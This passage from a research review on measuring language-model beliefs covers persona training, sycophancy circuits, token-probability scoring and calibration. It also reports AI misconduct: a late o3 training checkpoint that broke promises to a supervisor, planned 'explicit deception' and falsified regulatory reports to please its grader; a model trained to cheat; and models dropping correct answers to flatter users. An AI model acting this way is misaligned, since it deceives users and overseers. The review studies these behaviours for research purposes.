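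Harmful falsehoods had a weaker effect. Nickel carbonyl is a highly toxic compound that can form at room temperature, but one set of documents described Qwen3 as believing that it forms only under industrial conditions. The model adopted this error less under the two prompts that told it that it was Qwen3. It hardly ever adopted the idea that eating laundry detergent pods is safe, except in role-play. A pure predictor has no reason to protect the user, so the researchers think the network behaves more like an actor with values of its own. They also considered whether the harmful claims were just less plausible, but doubt that this matters much in such training. A reader commented that post-training may instead have taught the model to suppress dangerous content whatever process generates it, in which case the underlying process could still be a predictor. Harm isn't the only factor, because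 the model also largely rejected a harmless error about haemoglobin.

One of the harmless errors was the claim that the Great Wall is visible from space. The control failed for this claim because the model repeated it as much when told it was Claude as when told it was Qwen3. The researchers point out that the model had already learned this misconception in pre-training. Perhaps the documents made the model more likely to produce the myth for any speaker, or perhaps the model predicts that AI assistants in general will repeat it.

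The researchers also tested whether the model would feign ignorance. They taught it facts from 2025 and that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A good predictor of Qwen3 should then decline to answer questions about 2025. But refusals depended far more on whether the model knew the answer than on whether Qwen3 was supposed to know it. Before learning the facts, the model refused 36 to 56% of the time. Afterward, it refused 5% of the time as Qwen3, 6% with the longer prompt and 17% in role-play, compared with 2% as Claude and 0% without a system prompt.

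The researchers doubt that even the positive results support the predictor hypothesis. They find it very plausible that "You are Qwen3" works as an instruction to behave as Qwen3 reportedly behaves, since companies train their models to play the characters that system prompts assign. Also, if the model takes itself to be Qwen3 by default, a predictor should have made Qwen3's mistakes without a system prompt too, but the model made fewer of them than it did under the Qwen prompts. The researchers propose training the identity into the model and then asking the questions with no system prompt. When they put the documents into the conversation instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 had the false belief but did not adopt it. They call the study a negative result overall and conclude that Qwen3-32B is mostly well described as just being Qwen3.

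### Deferring to the user

A model is sycophantic when it changes a correct answer to agree with the user. The usual explanation is training on human preferences, because people tend to reward agreement. Counting changed answers is a poor test of this explanation, because an answer changes only if the user's influence outweighs how firmly the model held it, and the count depends on both.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure them separately. They give a model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" and read the probabilities of the option letters. If p₀ is the probability without the suggestion and p the probability with it, then

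gap₀ = log p₀(own answer) − log p₀(suggested answer)

push = gap₀ − [log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)].

The model can adopt the suggestion only if the push is at least as large as gap₀. Suppose one model answers "No" to the Great Wall question with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.6, and both answer "Yes" otherwise. If a user who believes the myth pushes each model by 1, the first model's probability of "No" drops to about 0.60 and it still answers "No", while the second's drops to about 0.36 and it switches to "Yes". The user influenced both models equally, but only one changed its answer.

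Across 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages, Yao and colleagues found that deferring to claims in the prompt has a different origin from dropping an answer when the user objects. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable source's claim did. Post-trained models ranked the sources in the same order. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right."), but every post-trained checkpoint did so more often than its base model, regardless of how certain it had been of the answer.

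Sycophancy may come more from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example dialogues, than from the preference training that follows. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied three sycophancy tests at each stage and found sycophancy well established by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training often added little. In all three models studied, the four most sycophantic datasets came from the supervised stage.

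Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, located the point in the network where a user's opinion takes effect. A model processes text in successive layers, in which attention heads carry information from one token to another. Chen and colleagues took science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, but wrongly when the user favored a wrong option. They copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer or head at a time, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. For comparison, they swapped the labels of two options, which changes the correct letter without adding an opinion.

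The user's opinion had an effect from about layer 12, before the model began to retrieve its answer in layer 17. A few early attention heads register which option the user prefers, and later heads then retrieve that option instead of the correct one. When Chen and colleagues replaced the output of just four of the early heads, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 100% to 13.5%. The starting share was 100% because of how they had selected the questions.

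They then repeated the analysis on the base version of the same model, comparing the ten most influential heads of each kind.

| | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both versions | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between versions | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope of chat effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect, base version | 0.051 | about 0.12 |
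| Average effect, chat version | 0.116 | about 0.12 |

Post-training left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged and more than doubled the effect of the heads that carry the user's opinion. A wrong answer that follows a user's hint is therefore weak evidence that post-training has damaged the model's knowledge. But this result comes from one pair of eight-billion-parameter models. Only the chat version received the questions in a chat template, so part of the difference may come from the format.

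When the user only expressed doubt and named no alternative, a largely different set of heads became important, and several of them encoded the correct answer just as the model was about to abandon it. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that giving in to an objection has a different origin from deferring to a claim.

### Siding with the grader

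Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce outputs that score well, so it may teach the model to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to detect in ordinary behaviour because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that pursues the grader's approval acts the same as one that does what its developers intend.

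A prompt that announces the grader's preferences is not a reliable test, since a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a trap. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic documents, as in the Qwen3 study, to train two copies of a model. For one copy, the grader G rewards some feature f of the output while another party D, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

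grader gap = rate of f (G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate of f (G wants not-f, D wants f).

The opposing party is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They began with neutral habits, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. On average, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. They then tested honesty against finishing the task by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

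| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If a researcher had tested only models that expected a reward for honesty, the late checkpoint would have looked like the more honest one. In one transcript, it described its plan as "explicit deception" in its private reasoning and then carried it out. The same pattern appeared in a test that put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

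The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tests the method on models with known aims, and the method mostly identified which party a model had learned to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on tasks where it learned to cheat, and in that version the average gap on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the rates may not hold for released models that have had safety training.

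The experiment also concerns promises and reports, not answers to general knowledge questions. When a grader marks general knowledge answers against a correct key, even a reward-seeking model has a reason to tell the truth. The risk that a model will say something it doesn't believe is greatest when the grader can't check the answer or prefers a particular one. These are often the questions where researchers most want to know what a model believes.

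### Long conversations and small changes of wording

What a model has read earlier in a conversation can also change its answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after a debate, an attempt at persuasion, a long reading or web research. They also recorded the models' actions, mostly choices of tools that implied a view.

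| Model and activity | Stated answers that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate on moral and safety questions | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, the same debates | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, long political reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, long political reading | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5, political research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

The low figure for GPT-5's stated answers after research suggests that random variation explains little of its shift after reading. Arguments on the topic may not explain it either. Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90% of its answers on the selected topics after reading conservative texts, compared with 90% after reading the full text. Grok 4 seems to have picked up the texts' general outlook, much as a base model infers an author from an opening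 paragraph. Geng and colleagues caution that their similarity measure may miss some relevant passages.

The wording of even a single sentence can affect a model's answer. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, described a scene to a model, added one new piece of information and asked for the probability of a statement about the scene. In 13 of 15 set-ups, the information moved the probability 2 to 9 percentage points further when it followed "Here is something else you learned" than when it followed "Someone said that". Discounting hearsay is reasonable, so this could be a real difference in belief. But in the set-ups that ran locally or through coding tools, hearsay also made the probability more likely to move in the wrong direction, which a simple discount would not do.

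Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number. In every set-up, this reduced the share of extreme answers (those within five points of 0 or 100%) by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Asking for five estimates gives the model no information about the scene, so it almost certainly changed the model's report rather than its belief.

### Changed beliefs and changed reports

Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' views as evidence and privately accept them, from normative conformity, in which people go along with others to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. Both kinds can produce the same answer in chat, so telling them apart requires more evidence.

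One clue is whether the model gives up firm answers as easily as shaky ones. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a claim, so it should mostly overturn answers the model was unsure of. Yao and colleagues found that when a user's objection named an alternative, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones, which they interpret as compliance. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) found that certainty made every model tested less likely to give in, but under aggressive pressure one model still gave in more than 60% of the time when it was almost certain. Other results look more like a response to evidence. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), which put 23 models under pressure from peers, a stated reason was more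 persuasive than a show of confidence.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve open models and found that many of the attention heads that respond to a false statement on its own also respond when a user presses the same kind of falsehood on the model. Disabling these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% and left accuracy on factual statements at about 70%. Pandey concludes that the models detect the error and agree anyway, which would mean that sycophancy changes what they say rather than what they believe. The accuracy check is less informative for Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% both before and after the heads were disabled, about what guessing would achieve if half the statements were true.

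Chen and colleagues' results complicate this conclusion. If the user's opinion redirects the heads that retrieve the answer, the model may detect that the user is wrong without retrieving the right answer, even though that answer is still stored in its parameters. The model would then not have been persuaded, but it would not be hiding an answer it had worked out either.

A follow-up question that depends on the disputed fact can help tell these cases apart. If a model concedes the Great Wall myth to an insistent user but still correctly states how wide an object must be to be visible from space, its belief probably didn't change. A wrong width would be harder to interpret, because a model can also adjust later answers to match what it has already conceded.

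## What do token probabilities show that a direct question does not?

When a chat model answers "No" to the Great Wall question, the word may have had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. A researcher who can read the probabilities can tell these cases apart, and can also score statements that the model would never write in reply to a question. But these are probabilities of words, so the researcher has to make several choices to turn them into a measure of belief, and each choice can change the conclusion.

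### Three calculations

The simplest score is the probability of a whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since such products quickly become tiny, researchers add logarithms instead. For a text s with tokens t₁ to tₙ,

log P(s) = Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Suppose a model assigns the opening "From the surface of the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" a log-probability of −30. (The numbers in this example are invented, and the logarithms are natural.) If the next word is "clearly" with probability 0.10, and "visible" follows it with probability 0.60, the sentence ending in "clearly visible" scores −30 + log 0.10 + log 0.60 = −32.81. If "not" has a probability of 0.20 and "visible" after it 0.45, the sentence ending in "not visible" scores −32.41.

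Neither score means much alone, because most of it comes from the opening, which has no bearing on whether the Wall is visible. Comparing two completions y₁ and y₂ of the same opening x removes the shared part:

Δ = log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x).

Here Δ = log 0.06 − log 0.09 ≈ −0.4, so the model finds "not visible" 1.5 times as likely as "clearly visible".

The third calculation uses a question. The researcher presents the claim that the Wall is visible, asks whether it is true or false, and computes

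P("True") / [P("True") + P("False")].

One score divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.15 and "False" 0.45, the score is 0.25. This is the credence rule of Hofweber and colleagues, applied to different words. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compared this score with the undivided probability of "True". In English, a true statement scored higher than a false one 74% of the time with the division and 62% without it.

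The two completions imply a probability of 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4 for the myth, while the question implies 0.25. These two probabilities need not match.

### Length, wording and option order

Every extra token multiplies the probability of a text by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose to short ones.

| Completion | Token probabilities | Product | Log-probability | Average per token |
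|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clearly visible" | 0.10 × 0.60 | 0.060 | −2.81 | −1.41 |
| "far too narrow to see" | 0.12 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.50 | 0.010 | −4.60 | −0.92 |

The raw probability of the myth is six times that of the true answer. The usual correction divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives the true answer the higher score. But this correction is also biased, because the words "to see" are easy to predict after "far too narrow" and raise the average without adding any evidence about the Wall.

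Averaging per token sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) compared scoring rules on multiple-choice tests. With the largest GPT-3, averaging raised accuracy from 58% to 77% on a test of choosing how a passage continues, but lowered it from 74% to 67% on easy school science questions. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) also found mixed results on 1,444 pairs of correct and incorrect Ukrainian sentences. Averaging helped with the vocative, the form of a name used to address someone, which takes about half a token more than the ordinary form, but it made results worse for all five other kinds of error.

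A second distortion arises because one answer can be worded in many ways. Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A." The last result doesn't show that the model believed Canada had more people. "U.S. of A." had a low probability because few people write it, and most of the probability went to more common names for the country.

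Their correction divides by how likely the wording is without the question:

score(y) = log [P(y | question) / P(y | neutral lead-in)].

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.12 after the Great Wall question and 0.10 after the words "The answer is" alone. The question has made "Yes" 1.2 times as likely. If "Not remotely" goes from 0.0002 to 0.004, the question has made it 20 times as likely, so the rule picks it even though it is rare. For the largest GPT-3, this rule raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33% to 58%. On the easy school science questions, it scored 63%, compared with 74% for the raw probability.

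Another remedy is to list the acceptable wordings of each answer and combine their probabilities. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) takes the logarithm of their average probability. Suppose the true answer has three listed wordings with probabilities 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01, and the myth has one with 0.06. The myth has the higher average, 0.06 to 0.05, but the true answer has the higher sum, 0.15 to 0.06. The sum is closer to the probability that the model gives some version of the answer, which is what researchers usually want to know, but it is biased towards whichever answer has the more complete list.

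Lettered options avoid the problem of wording and introduce a preference for certain positions. Suppose a model chooses between A, "visible", and B, "not visible", and gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. After a swap it gives A, now "not visible", 0.9 and B 0.1. It picks A both times, so a researcher who asks only once could get either verdict. The standard correction averages the log-odds of "not visible" over the two orders:

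½ [log (0.3 / 0.7) + log (0.9 / 0.1)] ≈ 0.67,

or odds of about two to one against the myth. A constant preference for A adds to one term what it takes from the other, so it cancels.

Babarytskyi and colleagues presented each pair of sentences in both orders to 19 models, and ten of them chose the same letter more than 95% of the time. Every base model chose the same sentence in both orders for fewer than a fifth of the pairs. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B did so for 19%, but its log-odds, averaged across the two orders, favoured the correct sentence in 85% of pairs. Babarytskyi and colleagues dismiss this score as a by-product of the model's preference for one position. That seems too strong, because a model that responded only to position would score about 50% after averaging. The model probably did distinguish good Ukrainian from bad, but this preference was weaker than its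 preference for one letter, so it was visible in the probabilities and largely hidden in the letters the model chose.

### First tokens and written answers

Many benchmarks score a chat model by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the first token of its reply, without letting it write the reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the most likely letter matched the answer the model went on to write. The table gives some of their results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

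| Chat model | First token and written answer differ | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The likeliest first letter and the written answer disagreed more often on survey questions about public issues, up to 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B, partly because that model often refused to answer. A refusal starts with a word such as "I", but one answer letter is still more probable than the others and is counted as the model's answer. Changes to the prompt also affected the first token more than the written answer. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the likeliest first letter for Llama 2 70B was C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were more evenly spread.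 *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers changed less when the prompt changed, except in a model whose first tokens already matched what it wrote.

These models are old, but the cause persists. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced Gemma 4 31B to begin its solutions to school arithmetic problems with various first tokens. The base model's solutions were correct 70% of the time after the most likely first token and 55% after the twentieth most likely. The chat version gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth less than one in a million, but its solutions were correct about equally often after either. The high probability it gave to one opening therefore had almost nothing to do with whether the answer would be right.

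A researcher can start the model's reply with a prefill such as "My answer is" and read the probabilities of the next token. The probabilities of the answer letters are then more likely to reflect a choice between answers. But the prefill also prevents the model from refusing or reasoning first, so this method may measure an answer that the model would never have given.

### Hu and Levy's comparison

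The main argument that token probabilities are worth making these corrections for comes from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). At the time, linguists were asking chat models whether sentences were grammatical and drawing conclusions about what the models had learned. Hu and Levy pointed out that such a question tests both whether the model has learned a rule and whether it can report the result of applying it. They compared direct questions with probability measurements on four tasks.

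| Task | Direct measure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a sentence's last word | Probability of "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large" | Which word should come next? |
| Choose between two last words | Probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words is likelier? |
| Judge a single sentence | Probabilities of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" | Is this a good English sentence? |
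| Compare two sentences | The same two probabilities | Which sentence is better? |

The experiments used three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. Each question came in three versions. The simplest put the sentence right before the model's answer. Another gave the task as an instruction to a writing assistant. The most complex put the question after the sentence, so the answer no longer continued the sentence.

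The direct measure of token probabilities nearly always did best. It had an advantage on the first task, since the network computes next-word predictions, but the two sentence tasks have an outside standard of correctness. The exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models, which did relatively well on the choice between words when given the complex question. In a small follow-up in Chinese, the questions also identified the better sentence more often, 80% of the time compared with 60% for the direct measure.

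Hu and Levy also compared how strongly the direct measure and the question favoured the right answer on each item, and calculated the correlation between the two. The correlation weakened as the task moved from predicting a word to comparing sentences, and as the prompt moved from the simple question to the complex one. A model's answer to a question about language is therefore a poor guide to the probabilities it uses to write, and it gets worse as the question looks less like ordinary text to continue.

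Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not show that a model lacks a rule. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence, which is what a speaker knows, and performance, which is what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that the distinction does not apply to language models, because a model never gets tired or runs out of time, so its mistakes must reflect what it has learned. Hu and Levy reply that a model's competence could be the information in its probabilities for sentences, and its performance could be its answers to questions. By the same reasoning, a false "Yes" to the Great Wall question would not show that the model lacks the fact.

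### Does a model consult its own probabilities?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They computed Δ for about a thousand pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then asked the models about the same pairs in eight ways, averaging over both orders of the options. Both methods were accurate, so the models understood the questions. But the two methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models below 70 billion parameters were more accurate when judged by their probabilities, while larger ones were more accurate when asked.

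They also tested whether a model introspects, meaning that it draws on its own probabilities when it answers, by comparing it with a nearly identical model. Suppose models A and B differ only in the random numbers that started their training. Both have learned much the same grammar, so A's answers will match B's probabilities fairly well. If A introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities even better. Comparing A only with a very different model would not be enough, because A's answers would match A's probabilities better even without introspection.

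Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model. The correlation between a model's answers and any model's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were. It never exceeded 0.25, partly because the test left out the easy pairs, on which nearly all models and methods agreed. They then repeated the test with word prediction, including nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where no correct answer could make all the models agree, and again found no sign of privileged access. Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, and they accept that larger or closed models might behave differently.

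How much this matters depends on what counts as introspection. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition in 2025: a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. A person whose temperature was taken while they slept can wake up, read the thermometer and correctly report whether they have a fever, but anyone else could read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that a model introspects only if its process for learning about its internal state is more reliable than any process an outsider could carry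 out with the same amount of computation or less.

They also tested the elephant example on four GPT-4 and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when asked for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. Their estimates of their own temperature were no more accurate than their estimates of other models' temperatures, or than guessing.

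The stricter definition is the relevant one for measuring belief. If a chat model reports being 90% sure that the Wall is invisible from the Moon, the lightweight definition could count this as introspection even if the model had inferred the figure from its own earlier answer, as a researcher could. The model's report adds information only if the model has better access to its own state than the researcher does. Other researchers have found evidence of such access in models trained to predict their own behaviour, so whether models in general have it is still an open question.

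### Production and comprehension

Later results have weakened the view that probabilities are the better measure. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested whether 17 post-trained models prefer sentences that emphasise the right word. If someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer, while "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. The test used 282 such pairs, with the emphasis marked by capitals, bold type or italics. Every model's probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance. In the small models, probabilities were also more accurate than both kinds of question. But some larger models did much better when shown both sentences and asked to choose. Gemma 4 31B reached 95% this way, well above the score from its probabilities.

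Pasternak's explanation is that these models seldom write emphasised words unprompted, so both sentences are unlikely as replies and the difference between them is hard to detect. This matters less when the sentences are part of the question. Pasternak tested the explanation by marking emphasis with random strings of punctuation, which the models would be even less likely to write. The probabilities lost more accuracy than the forced choice did, even after allowing for their higher starting accuracy in many models. The forced choice was significantly more accurate than the probabilities in twelve cases, up from five.

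On this view, probabilities test something like production, questions test something like comprehension, and neither is the true measure of what a model has learned. The experiment strongly supports the narrower claim that probabilities are a poor guide to sentences that a model would not normally write. This matters for chat models because post-training has given them a particular style. For example, a blunt "You are wrong about the Wall" may be an improbable reply because the Assistant is polite. Pasternak suggests testing plainly false statements next, since a model may be just as unlikely to write those.

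Two other studies contradict a general ranking of the methods. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all". Direct probabilities were less accurate than questions in almost every model and setting, and the two were only weakly correlated, mostly at 0.10 to 0.25. Babarytskyi and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods in three of the four models that chose the same sentence often enough for a fair comparison.

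A fifth model of theirs, Lapa, just missed that cut-off and shows that a model can identify a rule without following it. Lapa, which is post-trained and adapted to Ukrainian, picked the correct sentence in 98.6% of all pairs when asked which was correct. Even if all its errors had been on the vocative, it would have got about 93% of the vocative pairs right. Its probabilities favoured the correct vocative in only 58% of them, compared with 8% for models without Ukrainian adaptation. Babarytskyi and colleagues found that the commonly used set phrases the models got wrong were those where most Ukrainians use the non-standard form. In such cases the probabilities reflect what people write, while a question can bring out the form that reference books recommend.

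### Correct answers and wrong continuations

A model can also state a probability correctly and then write text that does not reflect it. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.3 70B statistics about hospital staff. Surgical wards employed 18% of the staff, of whom 8% had burnout and 13% had anxiety. Among the rest, 16% had burnout and 10% had anxiety. Sam works in the hospital, but the prompt does not mention which ward. Sam's chance of burnout is therefore 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% ≈ 14.6%, and of anxiety 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% ≈ 10.5%.

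In a multiple-choice question about Sam's chance of anxiety, the model gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. Mondal and colleagues then wrote the start of a reply, stopping just before it named what Sam was most likely to suffer from based on the data, and measured the probabilities of the next word. The model gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%. When they let it continue, it correctly calculated a 14.56% chance of burnout and a 10.54% chance of anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

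Ten models showed the same pattern across about 1,300 scenarios with dice, coins, choices and diagnoses. When asked directly, most models could answer that two options were equally likely, but in a continuation they gave the first option a probability of between 0.72 and 0.99. Mentioning an earlier, independent die roll also changed their probabilities for the next roll.

Some of this gap arises because the continuation requires comparing three conditions, which is harder than giving the one percentage that the question about Sam asks for. The dice results may also reflect the fact that people who make up dice rolls for a story don't choose them independently, so a good predictor of text need not behave like a fair die. The continuations were prefills inside the chat template, so they show how the Assistant continues from words it did not generate, not how a base model would complete a document.

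The diagnosis is harder to explain away because the model presented it as following from the data. The model had the information to compute the right figures, but the figures had no effect on its conclusion, so they fail Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. So a correct answer to a question is weak evidence that the same information will guide what the model writes elsewhere. A model might answer "No" when asked whether the Great Wall is visible from space and still write a short story in which an astronaut admires it from a window, though the conventions of fiction could also explain that.

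### Likely sentences and true sentences

Nearly all of the evidence so far concerns grammar, style or plausibility, and there is a reason not to extend it to facts without further tests. Roughly,

log P(sentence) = log P(message) + log P(wording | message).

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" express the same message, so the probability of the message cancels out when the two sentences are compared, and the remaining difference reflects grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) set out a theory of when this works and tested it on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, probability was informative within closely matched pairs but did poorly at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that were not matched.

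A true statement and a false one say different things, so the difference in their probabilities depends partly on how often people say each one. A good predictor should assign a higher probability to "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon", which is false but common, than to "The Great Wall is not visible from Jupiter", which is true but which hardly anyone has had reason to write.

Even so, truth leaves some trace in the probabilities. Srey and colleagues scored short factual statements with 12 base models and their post-trained versions, none larger than 14 billion parameters. In English, the plain likelihood of a statement ranked a true one above a false one 73% of the time, almost as often as the normalised "True" score. A third method did slightly better, at 78%. It compares how likely the same statement is under two headings:

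evidence = log P(claim | a true statement follows) − log P(claim | a false statement follows).

Suppose the Great Wall myth has a log-probability of −14.0 under a heading for true statements and −12.5 under one for false statements. If true and false statements are equally common, the difference of −1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.18 that the myth is true. Both log-probabilities are for the same words, so the effects of length, rare wording and popularity should largely cancel. Amram used the same idea to detect a hidden intention. The method still relies on what the model has learned about texts that people label true or false, and people may label a widespread myth true.

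These scores are far too weak to settle a single claim. At 78%, a false statement scores higher than a true one in more than a fifth of random pairs. Averaged over eight languages, the figure fell from 74% for base models reading plain text to 65% for post-trained models with a chat template. In Hindi it was only 58%, although the Hindi statements were translations of the English ones. Srey and colleagues trained one model to give Hindi statements the same evidence score as their English versions, without telling it which were true. Its success rate on new Hindi statements rose from 57% to 71%, so some of the earlier weakness probably came from how the language affected the probabilities, not from missing facts.

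Researchers have also begun to directly compare the facts that models generate with those they judge to be correct. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes a model that answers "London" when asked for the capital of France from one that accepts the statement that the capital is London. *RankAlign* (2025) measures how closely generation and judgement agree. Across many possible answers, it correlates the log-odds that the model generates an answer with the log-odds that it replies "Yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. A high correlation for a question about the Great Wall would suggest that the model's completions and its yes-or-no judgements draw on the same information, though that information could be false.

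### When the probabilities are hidden

All of these methods need access that many developers do not give. Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their study because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for its chat models. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI also stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens in one of its remaining text-completion models. Most later comparisons use only open models for the same reason, so they provide little evidence about the closed models that most people use.

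Repeated sampling can partly substitute for reading token probabilities. If an answer has a probability of 0.2, it will usually appear between 12 and 28 times in 100 independent replies. This is enough to tell a firm "No" from a near tie, and it measures written answers instead of first tokens. Sampling can't reveal a preference between two statements that the model hardly ever writes, which is where token probabilities would be most useful. It also can't show the probability of an admission that post-training has made very rare.

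## Does chat training distort the probabilities?

Suppose a base model answers "No" to the Great Wall question with a probability of 0.70, and its chat version with 0.97. Either number could be the better guide to what the network has learned about the Wall. A researcher can't tell which from one question, but can check over many questions whether answers with a probability of 0.97 are right 97% of the time. This match is called calibration, and most studies find that post-training makes it worse.

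### Expected calibration error

The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. If bin m holds nₘ of the N answers,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

Researchers typically use ten bins. This invented example has 100 answers in three.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Contribution to ECE |
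|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.080 |

The ECE is 0.135, and the model is overconfident in every bin. But a low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, which here would be 0.68 for every answer, right or wrong. The AUC, here the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, would reveal this problem, but it doesn't measure overconfidence. It stays the same if a model inflates all its confidences but keeps their order.

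### Base models and their chat versions

Early work found base models reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) mainly studied base models, but also tested one trained further on human feedback, which at first looked very miscalibrated. Dividing that model's log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5, the same for every test, largely fixed the problem. This adjustment would turn the 0.97 for "No" into 0.80, and it never changes which answer is most likely.

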